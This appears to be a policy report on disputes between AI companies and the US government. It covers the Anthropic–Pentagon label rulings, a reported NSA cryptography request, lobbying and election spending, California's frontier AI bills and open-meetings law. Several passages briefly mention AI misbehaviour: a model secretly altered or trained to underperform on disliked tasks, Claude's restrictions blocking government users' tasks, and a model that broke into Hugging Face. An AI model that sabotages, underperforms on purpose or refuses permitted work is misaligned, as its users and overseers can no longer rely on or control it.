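In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that a contract negotiation isn't protected speech. Lin replied that Anthropic had publicly discussed the proper limits on the government's use of frontier AI, which is a matter of public concern.

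She drew her evidence of motive largely from what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The only analysis behind the label was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

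The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly, but Lin found that it hadn't. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years without calling them a security risk. Its lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, so agreeing to the clause would not have removed the supposed danger.

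Lin also ruled that officials had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no warning and no chance to reply. A reply could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the company can't reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Lin read section 3252 as covering hidden sabotage, not a company's open insistence on its terms. The government conceded that no statute authorised the boycott by contractors. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

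The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reviewed only the label under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend that label while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

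Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. Katsas reasoned that to "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and that Anthropic controls what Claude will do by training it. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". To the point about Anthropic's lack of access, Katsas replied that the military will need new versions, each of which the company will shape. He added that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and thought it innocent. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

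The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It also found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March, responded to them and still lost.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". She read it as covering only subversive, deceptive acts because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and the law's history supported that reading. She objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor able to enforce limits that the Pentagon dislikes would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The quotation comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA,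 a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. Henderson also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 law. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive, because both courts were looking at the same officials in the same week. Katsas explains well why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but Lin better explains why officials went on to denounce Anthropic in public and announce a boycott, when they could have ended the contract and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the transition.

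On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, since the full court rarely rehears cases. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider measures remained blocked.

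### When persuasion becomes coercion

Anthropic could prove its case in California partly because the president and the defence secretary had posted their reasons online. Officials usually apply pressure more quietly. Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private party to do something that officials have not ordered by law. When US Steel and other producers raised prices in April 1962, President Kennedy denounced them at a press conference, and the Pentagon began moving orders to steelmakers that hadn't raised their prices. The companies gave in within days. White House officials used similar methods inside the government when they told the US testing centre to stop releasing reports, but an agency has no free-speech rights against the president.

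American officials may criticise a company and ask it to change its behaviour, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech they couldn't ban directly. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. The commission couldn't punish anyone itself, but the court ruled that its notices amounted to informal censorship, because people don't lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threats.

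The court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of telling the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. They asked whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had developed four considerations to help answer this, none of them decisive alone:

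- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

Judge Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's claim that a dispute over contracts couldn't involve speech. The official in that case, Vullo, had also acted through business relationships. The National Rifle Association won on the principle but got no damages from Vullo. An appeals court held in 2025 that she was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

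Proving that government pressure caused harm can be even harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked legal standing, the right to bring the case. They needed to show that pressure from officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them in the near future, but the platforms had begun restricting similar posts before many of their conversations with officials. The court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

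*Murthy* makes quiet government pressure on AI companies difficult to challenge. The pressured company has the best evidence, but it may stay silent to keep its contracts. A researcher or customer harmed by the company's decision usually can't find out what officials said, and the company can nearly always point to its own reason for the decision.

### The NSA and the code-breaking research

A request reported in December 2026 shows how hard these rules are to apply when little is public. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story of 3 December, which cited people familiar with the matter. They said the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating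 closely with the agency. The Financial Times reported that unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies had alarmed the agency.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's effort to "a secret regulatory regime".

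If the original report is accurate, the wording and consequences show little sign of coercion, because the sources described a request and no one has reported a threat. The NSA has no general power to forbid private research. But the Rhode Island commission couldn't prosecute anyone either, and the NSA has considerable power over these two companies. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Trump's June order, and the agency has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos.

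It is harder to know how the companies understood the message. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a security risk in March, and the Commerce Department had halted exports of its models in June, so Anthropic might reasonably worry about refusing another national-security agency, even one that made no threat. OpenAI had faced neither measure, so the same message could have seemed milder to it. However, a court would want evidence that the NSA was using any such fear, since past punishment by other departments doesn't turn every later request into a threat.

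The purpose of the request also matters. *Vullo* concerned an official who wanted to punish a group for its views. The NSA's apparent aim was to keep dangerous methods from spreading, whatever the researchers' opinions. Publishing a mathematical result is speech, but courts have given less guidance on whether the Constitution protects the research that comes before it. On the public evidence, the reported request looks more like lawful persuasion than coercion. It would look more like coercion if an official had linked it to a contract, an export licence or the status of a model.

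An outside cryptographer who wanted to read the findings would have little hope of challenging the NSA in court. The companies had good reasons of their own to restrict access, including their reputations and the risk of helping criminals, and their statement doesn't show whether they would have restricted it without hearing from the agency. The cryptographer would therefore struggle to prove that the government caused the decision, as the social-media users did in *Murthy*.

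### The same request in three forms

Congress could turn the same request into law by forbidding research into breaking certain ciphers without a licence. Every developer would face the same rule, and legislators would have to define the banned work. A company could challenge the law in court, where the government would need an exceptionally strong justification for a ban on publishing. Congress could also set an expiry date. But passing a law takes months, and the debate might reveal to foreign intelligence services which ciphers to study while American companies were waiting for permission.

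A published letter would be faster. In it, the NSA could ask all developers to pause, give its reasons in general terms, and promise that refusing would not affect contracts or reviews. Outside cryptographers could then argue that the pause would help foreign rivals or delay repairs to weak systems. Publication would also let outsiders judge the letter's tone, but it would not make every letter lawful, because some of Vullo's pressure on banks and insurers came in published guidance.

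A voluntary arrangement on public terms has a precedent. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms-export rules. The agency said he had written as a private citizen, but researchers were alarmed. In 1981 a study group of academics and an NSA representative proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Authors who disagreed with its comments could publish anyway.

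Suppose a Pentagon official whose office buys a company's models calls its chief executive and asks for the pause. The contract is up for renewal next month, but neither mentions it. The call could be the quickest way to stop a dangerous leak, or it could be a threat, and the executive may not know which. Nobody outside the call can object, and if the company agrees, its competitors may not learn that it has stopped work they are still free to do.

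The caller could easily make the request much less coercive. She could leave the purchasing office out of it, follow up with a letter, name the official responsible and state that the answer won't affect the contract. The agency could keep the technical details secret and still give congressional committees a copy of the letter.

### A supplier's limits and a customer's response

Hegseth objected to letting "unelected tech executives" decide what the armed forces may do. He had a point, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Commanders also need to know whether a tool will work before they rely on it, and no military would want to ask a supplier for permission during an operation. If every company set its own limits, the rules on surveillance would depend on which company won the contract.

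Limits that companies set also give the public weak protection. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* points out that on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic weakened its safety policy. It dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place, because its competitors were moving ahead. A company can abandon a limit on military use in the same way.

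These arguments give the government good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms, but they don't oblige Anthropic to sell without those terms. The company had put its limits in a contract that officials could read and reject. It also knew things about its product that a customer might not. Its limit on autonomous weapons was partly a warning about the product, as when an aircraft maker states a maximum load, which it can do without commanding the air force. Its limit on surveillance rested more on its view of what the law should allow. Congress has a better claim than any company to decide that, and it could do so for every supplier at once.

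Whether officials punished Anthropic for its terms depends on the measure. Cancelling the contract would not have been a punishment, because a customer may stop buying a product that doesn't suit it. Removing Claude from contractors' work on Pentagon systems is also defensible if officials doubted that it would perform as needed, although they could have done that without a label that suggests sabotage. Banning Claude from the arts endowment's website or forcing a contractor to replace its customer-service chatbot would not have made any weapon more reliable, so those measures make sense mainly as a warning to other companies.

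The warning could also make the military less secure. If a supplier can be given the label for stating its limits openly, the next supplier has a reason to accept any clause and keep its reservations to itself. That supplier could still train its model to perform badly at tasks the company dislikes, and the Pentagon would find out only through testing. This would be much closer than openly stated limits to the hidden interference that Lin and Henderson thought Congress had in mind.

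If the government couldn't replace a supplier's model, it would have a better case for overriding the supplier's terms and could try to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had threatened. An order under that act would have a stated legal basis, and the company could contest it in court without carrying a label meant for saboteurs. Nobody knows whether the act can force a developer to drop its terms of use or retrain a model. The Pentagon didn't need to test this in Anthropic's case, because nine weeks after Trump's post it announced agreements with eight other companies.

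## Evidence on how far companies change public decisions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is unusually well documented because it went to court, where judges could read the emails and memos behind the decision. Most decisions about AI are much less well documented. A company meets officials to ask for something, a policy it likes appears months later, and outsiders have to guess whether the meeting influenced the policy.

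### What would prove influence

To show that a company changed a public decision, a researcher needs four things:

1. a specific decision, such as a clause in a bill
2. evidence of what the company wanted before officials decided
3. a channel through which the company reached them, such as a letter or a meeting
4. a reason to think that they would otherwise have decided differently.

A government may do what a company wanted without having been influenced by it, though critics of the industry often cite only such agreement as evidence of influence. Officials may have reached the same view by themselves, or the company may have endorsed a rule only once it saw that the rule was coming. If Hall and Deardorff are right about lobbying, companies also seek out officials who already agree with them. For example, the White House's August framework left out open models, which suited Nvidia, but officials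 had their own reason for doing so.

A company that opposes a law to the end may still have weakened it, so disagreement doesn't rule out influence. The four conditions also miss the indirect veto that Lindblom described, because it works without a company contacting anyone. Failure to prove influence is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

Proving regulatory capture takes more than proving influence, because the outcome must also harm the public, as *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) emphasises. A company that persuades a regulator to adopt a better safety test has influenced the decision but has not captured the regulator. A bad law that no company asked for isn't capture either.

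### What companies spend

Federal filings show how much companies spend on lobbying in Washington. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, compiled the figures for the second quarter of 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
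| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI still spend less on lobbying than Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, but their spending is growing quickly. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, both company records at the time (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Anthropic's half-year total was higher than its total for all of 2025. In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, again more than any other large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

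These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, including tax and privacy, so Meta's figure overstates what it spends on AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counted only AI-related work and found that clients of all kinds paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for it in 2025.

A lobbying filing doesn't show what the money achieved. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the second quarter Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, among other issues, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department halted exports of Anthropic's models in June and relented after the company added safeguards. Those safeguards could explain the change without any lobbying.

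Election spending is larger, and AI companies and their leaders have funded opposing sides. Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in OpenAI financed Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. Another network, Public First, launched months later to counter it and says it supports tighter regulation. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. These details come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of Federal Election Commission records for The Intercept.

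Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the network, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is about eleven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, but Earle reports that the nonprofit gave $3 million to a committee backing a congressional candidate. Both accounts can be true if the $3 million came from another donor or from an unrestricted gift. Even so, a restricted gift can pay for a group's other work, which frees the rest of its money for campaigns.

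The candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. The result doesn't prove that Leading the Future's spending caused his defeat, since groups on the other side also spent heavily and Lasher was a former aide to the retiring congressman. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

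After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would also predict this retreat.

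The ads suggest that the donors cared more about winning allies in both parties than about persuading voters on AI. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior" (Koltai, 2026, in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*).

The two networks' primary spending is part of a larger total. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. Meta also set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

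### Whether money buys meetings

Donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them and might have met them anyway, so it is hard to tell whether a donation bought a meeting. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) addressed this problem with an experiment.

The researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In summer 2013 the group emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, and asked each office to meet about a dozen local CREDO members. All of the CREDO members had given money to political campaigns, but the group told only a random third of the offices this, describing the visitors as "active political donors". It described them to the other offices as "concerned constituents".

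The visitors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations (about 8 of 64) and in 2.4% of the others (about 3 of 127). Offices that knew were only slightly more likely to grant a meeting of any kind (48% against 43%), but their meetings were with more senior people. Because so few meetings were with senior people, the true ratio could be well above or below five to one, though a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

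The email didn't claim that the visitors had given to that politician. A company that has spent millions on a legislator's race would presumably get at least as good a reception. But the experiment covered one campaign group, one party and one bill, and it provides almost no evidence on whether access changes laws. Only nine members later sponsored the bill, an equal share of each experimental group, and Kalla and Broockman warn that this number is too small to support a conclusion.

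Guest lists, signed agreements and lobbying filings are strong evidence that frontier AI companies have access to officials, and the study of former congressional staff found that clients pay for connections. It is less clear how much of this access the companies owe to donations. Officials want to know what the next model can do, so they would probably meet the head of OpenAI or Anthropic even if he had never donated. Money may matter more for a smaller developer or a critic who has to compete for officials' time.

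### Who decides what the debate is about

A company with access can try to set the agenda by influencing which problems officials think about and which remedies they consider. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and academic research in 10. The experts worried less about the burdensome rules that Stigler expected incumbents to seek than about weak rules or none at all. Most didn't believe that American AI policy had been captured.

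These are informed impressions from people who watch policy being made, and they are valuable because so much policymaking happens in private. However, the interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of their answers. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI, and American policy has changed a great deal since early 2024.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and searched 100 news articles for them. Of these articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances of the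 mechanisms, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters stories.

The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24% compared with 5%. The team chose the forum articles because they dealt with these subjects, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage. But even those figures only show how often journalists reported something. How often it happened may be very different, since private meetings that nobody discovers aren't counted.

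The categories were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35. They then discussed each case until they agreed or dropped it. For example, one reader had classified a partnership between the French AI developer Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government. The team dropped that label and narrowed the category to explicit threats.

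Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether any mechanism changed a regulation. Many of the instances don't involve a public decision. Outside public messaging, the most common types were companies disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws. Their call to treat capture as an emergency therefore goes well beyond what a count of these instances can support.

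The study gives better evidence about language. Almost half the articles contained an argument that the team thought helped justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. In eight articles, officials adopted the industry's framing and also appealed to competitiveness. This fits the experts' view that companies shape the terms of debate. But politicians worried about competitiveness long before AI companies existed, so the shared vocabulary doesn't show who borrowed it from whom. The evidence for agenda-setting is moderate. Many informed people see it happening, but nobody has measured how different the agenda would be without the companies.

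### What companies tell regulators in public

Defenders of industry access argue that companies supply knowledge nobody else has, which is clearly true of some subjects. For example, only OpenAI's staff know how its unreleased models behaved in training, and an agency that refused to listen to them would write worse rules. Wei and colleagues also think some industry participation is desirable for this reason.

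The argument fits formal consultations less well. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. They collected 13,698 comments from ten agencies' consultations, removed very short ones, duplicates and supplementary files, and used language models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

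Businesses submitted more of these comments than any other kind of commenter but cited less evidence than other organisations. Comments from governments, universities, civil-society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did, so companies may leave the legal citations to them.

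Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between how often businesses and other organisations cite their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more. Of the 779 organisations they compared, 38 made more than half of all self-citations. These 38 included universities and civil-society groups as well as companies.

A citation count is a crude measure of knowledge. An engineer who describes a failure she saw in her own laboratory may have nothing to cite, and someone who cites 40 sources may have picked only those that suit their argument. For the same reason, Tran and colleagues seem too generous when they call civil-society groups that cite many kinds of sources "honest brokers". Companies may also save their best information for private meetings, partly to protect trade secrets. If so, the claim that they have unique knowledge applies mainly to those meetings, where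 outsiders can't check it.

The study doesn't measure what agencies did with the comments, because many of the consultations haven't led to a rule. Research on other subjects is mixed. In work that Tran and colleagues review, Susan Webb Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately influence final rules. But Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, so a company quoted in a final rule may not have changed it. Love argues that agencies often cite comments to protect themselves in court.

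### California's two AI bills

California offers a better test of changed outcomes because its legislature publishes each draft of a bill. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that became the state's frontier AI act.

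| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a risk framework and follow it |
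| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation | $1 million per violation |

The clearest case of influence came before the veto. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it, including by dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and preventing the state from punishing a developer before any harm had occurred. In August a committee removed the agency and largely limited penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and named Anthropic as a source.

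This case meets all four conditions. Outsiders can see the clause, the company's earlier letter, the channel and the sponsor's explanation of why he changed the text. The evidence of influence is stronger for the penalties than for the agency, because the committee's job was to examine costs and California had a large budget deficit, which could also explain the change to the agency. The case also shows that a company can have considerable influence without acting informally, since Anthropic made its requests in a public letter that rivals and critics could answer.

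The veto is harder to explain because the industry was divided. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead of the states. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. But Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. If companies caused the veto, the bill's opponents had more influence on Newsom than Anthropic or Musk did.

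Newsom gave a different reason, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That explanation looks weaker after SB 53 in 2025, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test that limits its strictest duties to fewer developers. SB 53 dropped the parts that would have burdened developers most, including the audits, the duty not to release a dangerous model and the heavy penalties.

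That pattern suggests company influence, but other explanations remain:

- Newsom may have feared for California's economy without anyone threatening to leave. He mentioned in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.
- People outside the large developers also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, other Democratic members of Congress and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.
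- He may have wanted better evidence first. After the veto he asked Li and other experts to advise him, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of which are in SB 53.

Newsom vetoed roughly one in six of the bills he received that year, so a veto alone isn't surprising. He had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the month before, which counts against the idea that he did whatever the industry wanted. The experts' advice wasn't fully independent of the industry, because Li had founded an AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. No public record shows which argument or conversation led to the veto.

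The 2025 bill raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A July draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let developers comply by following federal or European arrangements, and the final act lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Trade groups opposed the bill until the end, but it passed. These results partly match what companies wanted, but nobody involved has explained the changes as clearly as Wiener explained the August 2024 amendments.

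The evidence that companies change outcomes is therefore good for some individual clauses and much weaker for whole laws. Company opposition plausibly contributed to Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and the contrast between his stated reason and the bill he later signed strengthens that inference. Showing that he would have signed SB 1047 without that opposition would require testimony or records from his staff.

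### When "capture" is a fair description

Some people object, with some reason, that critics use "capture" for any policy they dislike. Safety groups suspected that the August framework was too lenient, while Adam Thierer thought it amounted to licensing, and both could have called it capture. In 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. People who disagree this much about what regulation is for will also disagree about whether a given law works against the public interest.

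The word "capture" can still be useful if the person using it first says what the policy was supposed to achieve. A law's stated purpose is often the fairest standard, because its supporters have already accepted it. A critic who thinks SB 1047's defeat was capture should name a protection that the public lost, show that companies caused the loss, and explain why the protection's benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks.

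Outside audits are a good candidate. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to hire an auditor in 2026, the year one of its models broke into Hugging Face. An auditor might have found the weakness in time, or might have checked only the paperwork and missed it. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment have since promised to hire outside auditors, which makes it harder to argue that audits were never worth the cost.

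## Laws on open meetings, public records and lobbying disclosure

Evidence of company influence is scarce partly because few conversations between companies and officials leave a public record. Three federal laws could provide one. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 opens the meetings of outside advisers to the public, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's documents, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes companies report their lobbying. But many dealings between frontier AI companies and officials fall outside all three laws.

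### When advisers become a committee

Congress, presidents and agencies create advisory committees to get expertise from outside the government. They may call them task forces, panels or councils, as Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024) notes, but the name doesn't affect whether the act applies. A lawyer would ask five questions:

1. Is there a group? Courts look for a fairly stable membership, some structure and a specific purpose. People who happen to attend the same briefing aren't a group.
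2. Did officials establish it or use it?
3. Does it give collective advice? Federal rules leave out meetings where officials hear each person's own view or simply exchange facts.
4. Does it include outsiders? The act doesn't cover a committee made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.
5. Does an exemption apply? The act's text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, exempts committees that the CIA or the Federal Reserve sets up or uses. It also exempts those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, if the director decides that national security prevents them from complying.

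If the act applies, officials must file a charter setting out the committee's task and choose members with a fair balance of views. They must announce meetings in advance, let the public attend and make the committee's papers available. They can close a session to discuss classified information or trade secrets. Members may also meet privately to do research or draft papers for the full committee, so they can finish much of the work before the public session.

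Court decisions limit the act's reach. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a committee of the American Bar Association, a private lawyers' group, that rated possible federal judges for the Justice Department. The court held that Congress had meant "utilized" more narrowly than its everyday sense, which would have covered the committee. Later decisions confined the word to groups that officials manage or control.

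*In re Cheney* (2005) concerned Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, whose official members all worked for the government. Two campaign groups argued that industry lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The D.C. Circuit held that an outsider counts as a member only if he has a vote or, where the group decides by consensus, a veto. An executive with neither can therefore attend every meeting and suggest wording for the final report without making the group subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

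Officials can also avoid the act by consulting companies one at a time. Oddly, the law then requires less openness for a series of private calls than for a committee where rivals hear and can contradict each other.

### The AI commission that had to open its meetings

The closest precedent for AI involves the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to recommend policy on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the head of Microsoft's research labs and the head of AI at Google Cloud. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the commission held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings in its first year, all closed to the public.

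The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in September 2019. The government argued that the commission wasn't an agency and so didn't have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed that December, because Congress had set the commission up as an establishment in the executive branch. The government then argued that an agency couldn't also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The commission therefore had to release existing documents on request, announce its meetings and publish its papers as it went.

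The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, seven weeks after the ruling. EPIC eventually received thousands of pages, including emails from Schmidt and the heads of Oracle and Amazon Web Services.

Openness let outsiders see more of the commission's work, but its effect on the commission's advice is less clear. The final report of March 2021 recommended risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI systems, but not the binding limits that EPIC had asked for. The ruling also came too late to open up the commission's first year, when it chose its projects and wrote an interim report in private.

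### The White House meetings of 2026

The answers to the five questions differ among the August meeting on the voluntary testing framework, the September signing of the Joint Commitment, and the committee of about ten people that Trump proposed the same day as the signing.

| Question | August meeting | September signing | Proposed committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a group? | Unclear: no full guest list, and no account of whether the same people met again | Arguably: six named companies that planned to keep meeting | Yes, if Trump appoints it |
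| Did officials establish or use it? | They chose the guests | The president invited the companies | Yes |
| Does it give collective advice? | Accounts differ | Mostly promises about the companies' own conduct | Probably, if it reports to the president |
| Does it include outsiders? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Does an exemption apply? | None known | None known | Possibly, if it works for the intelligence director |

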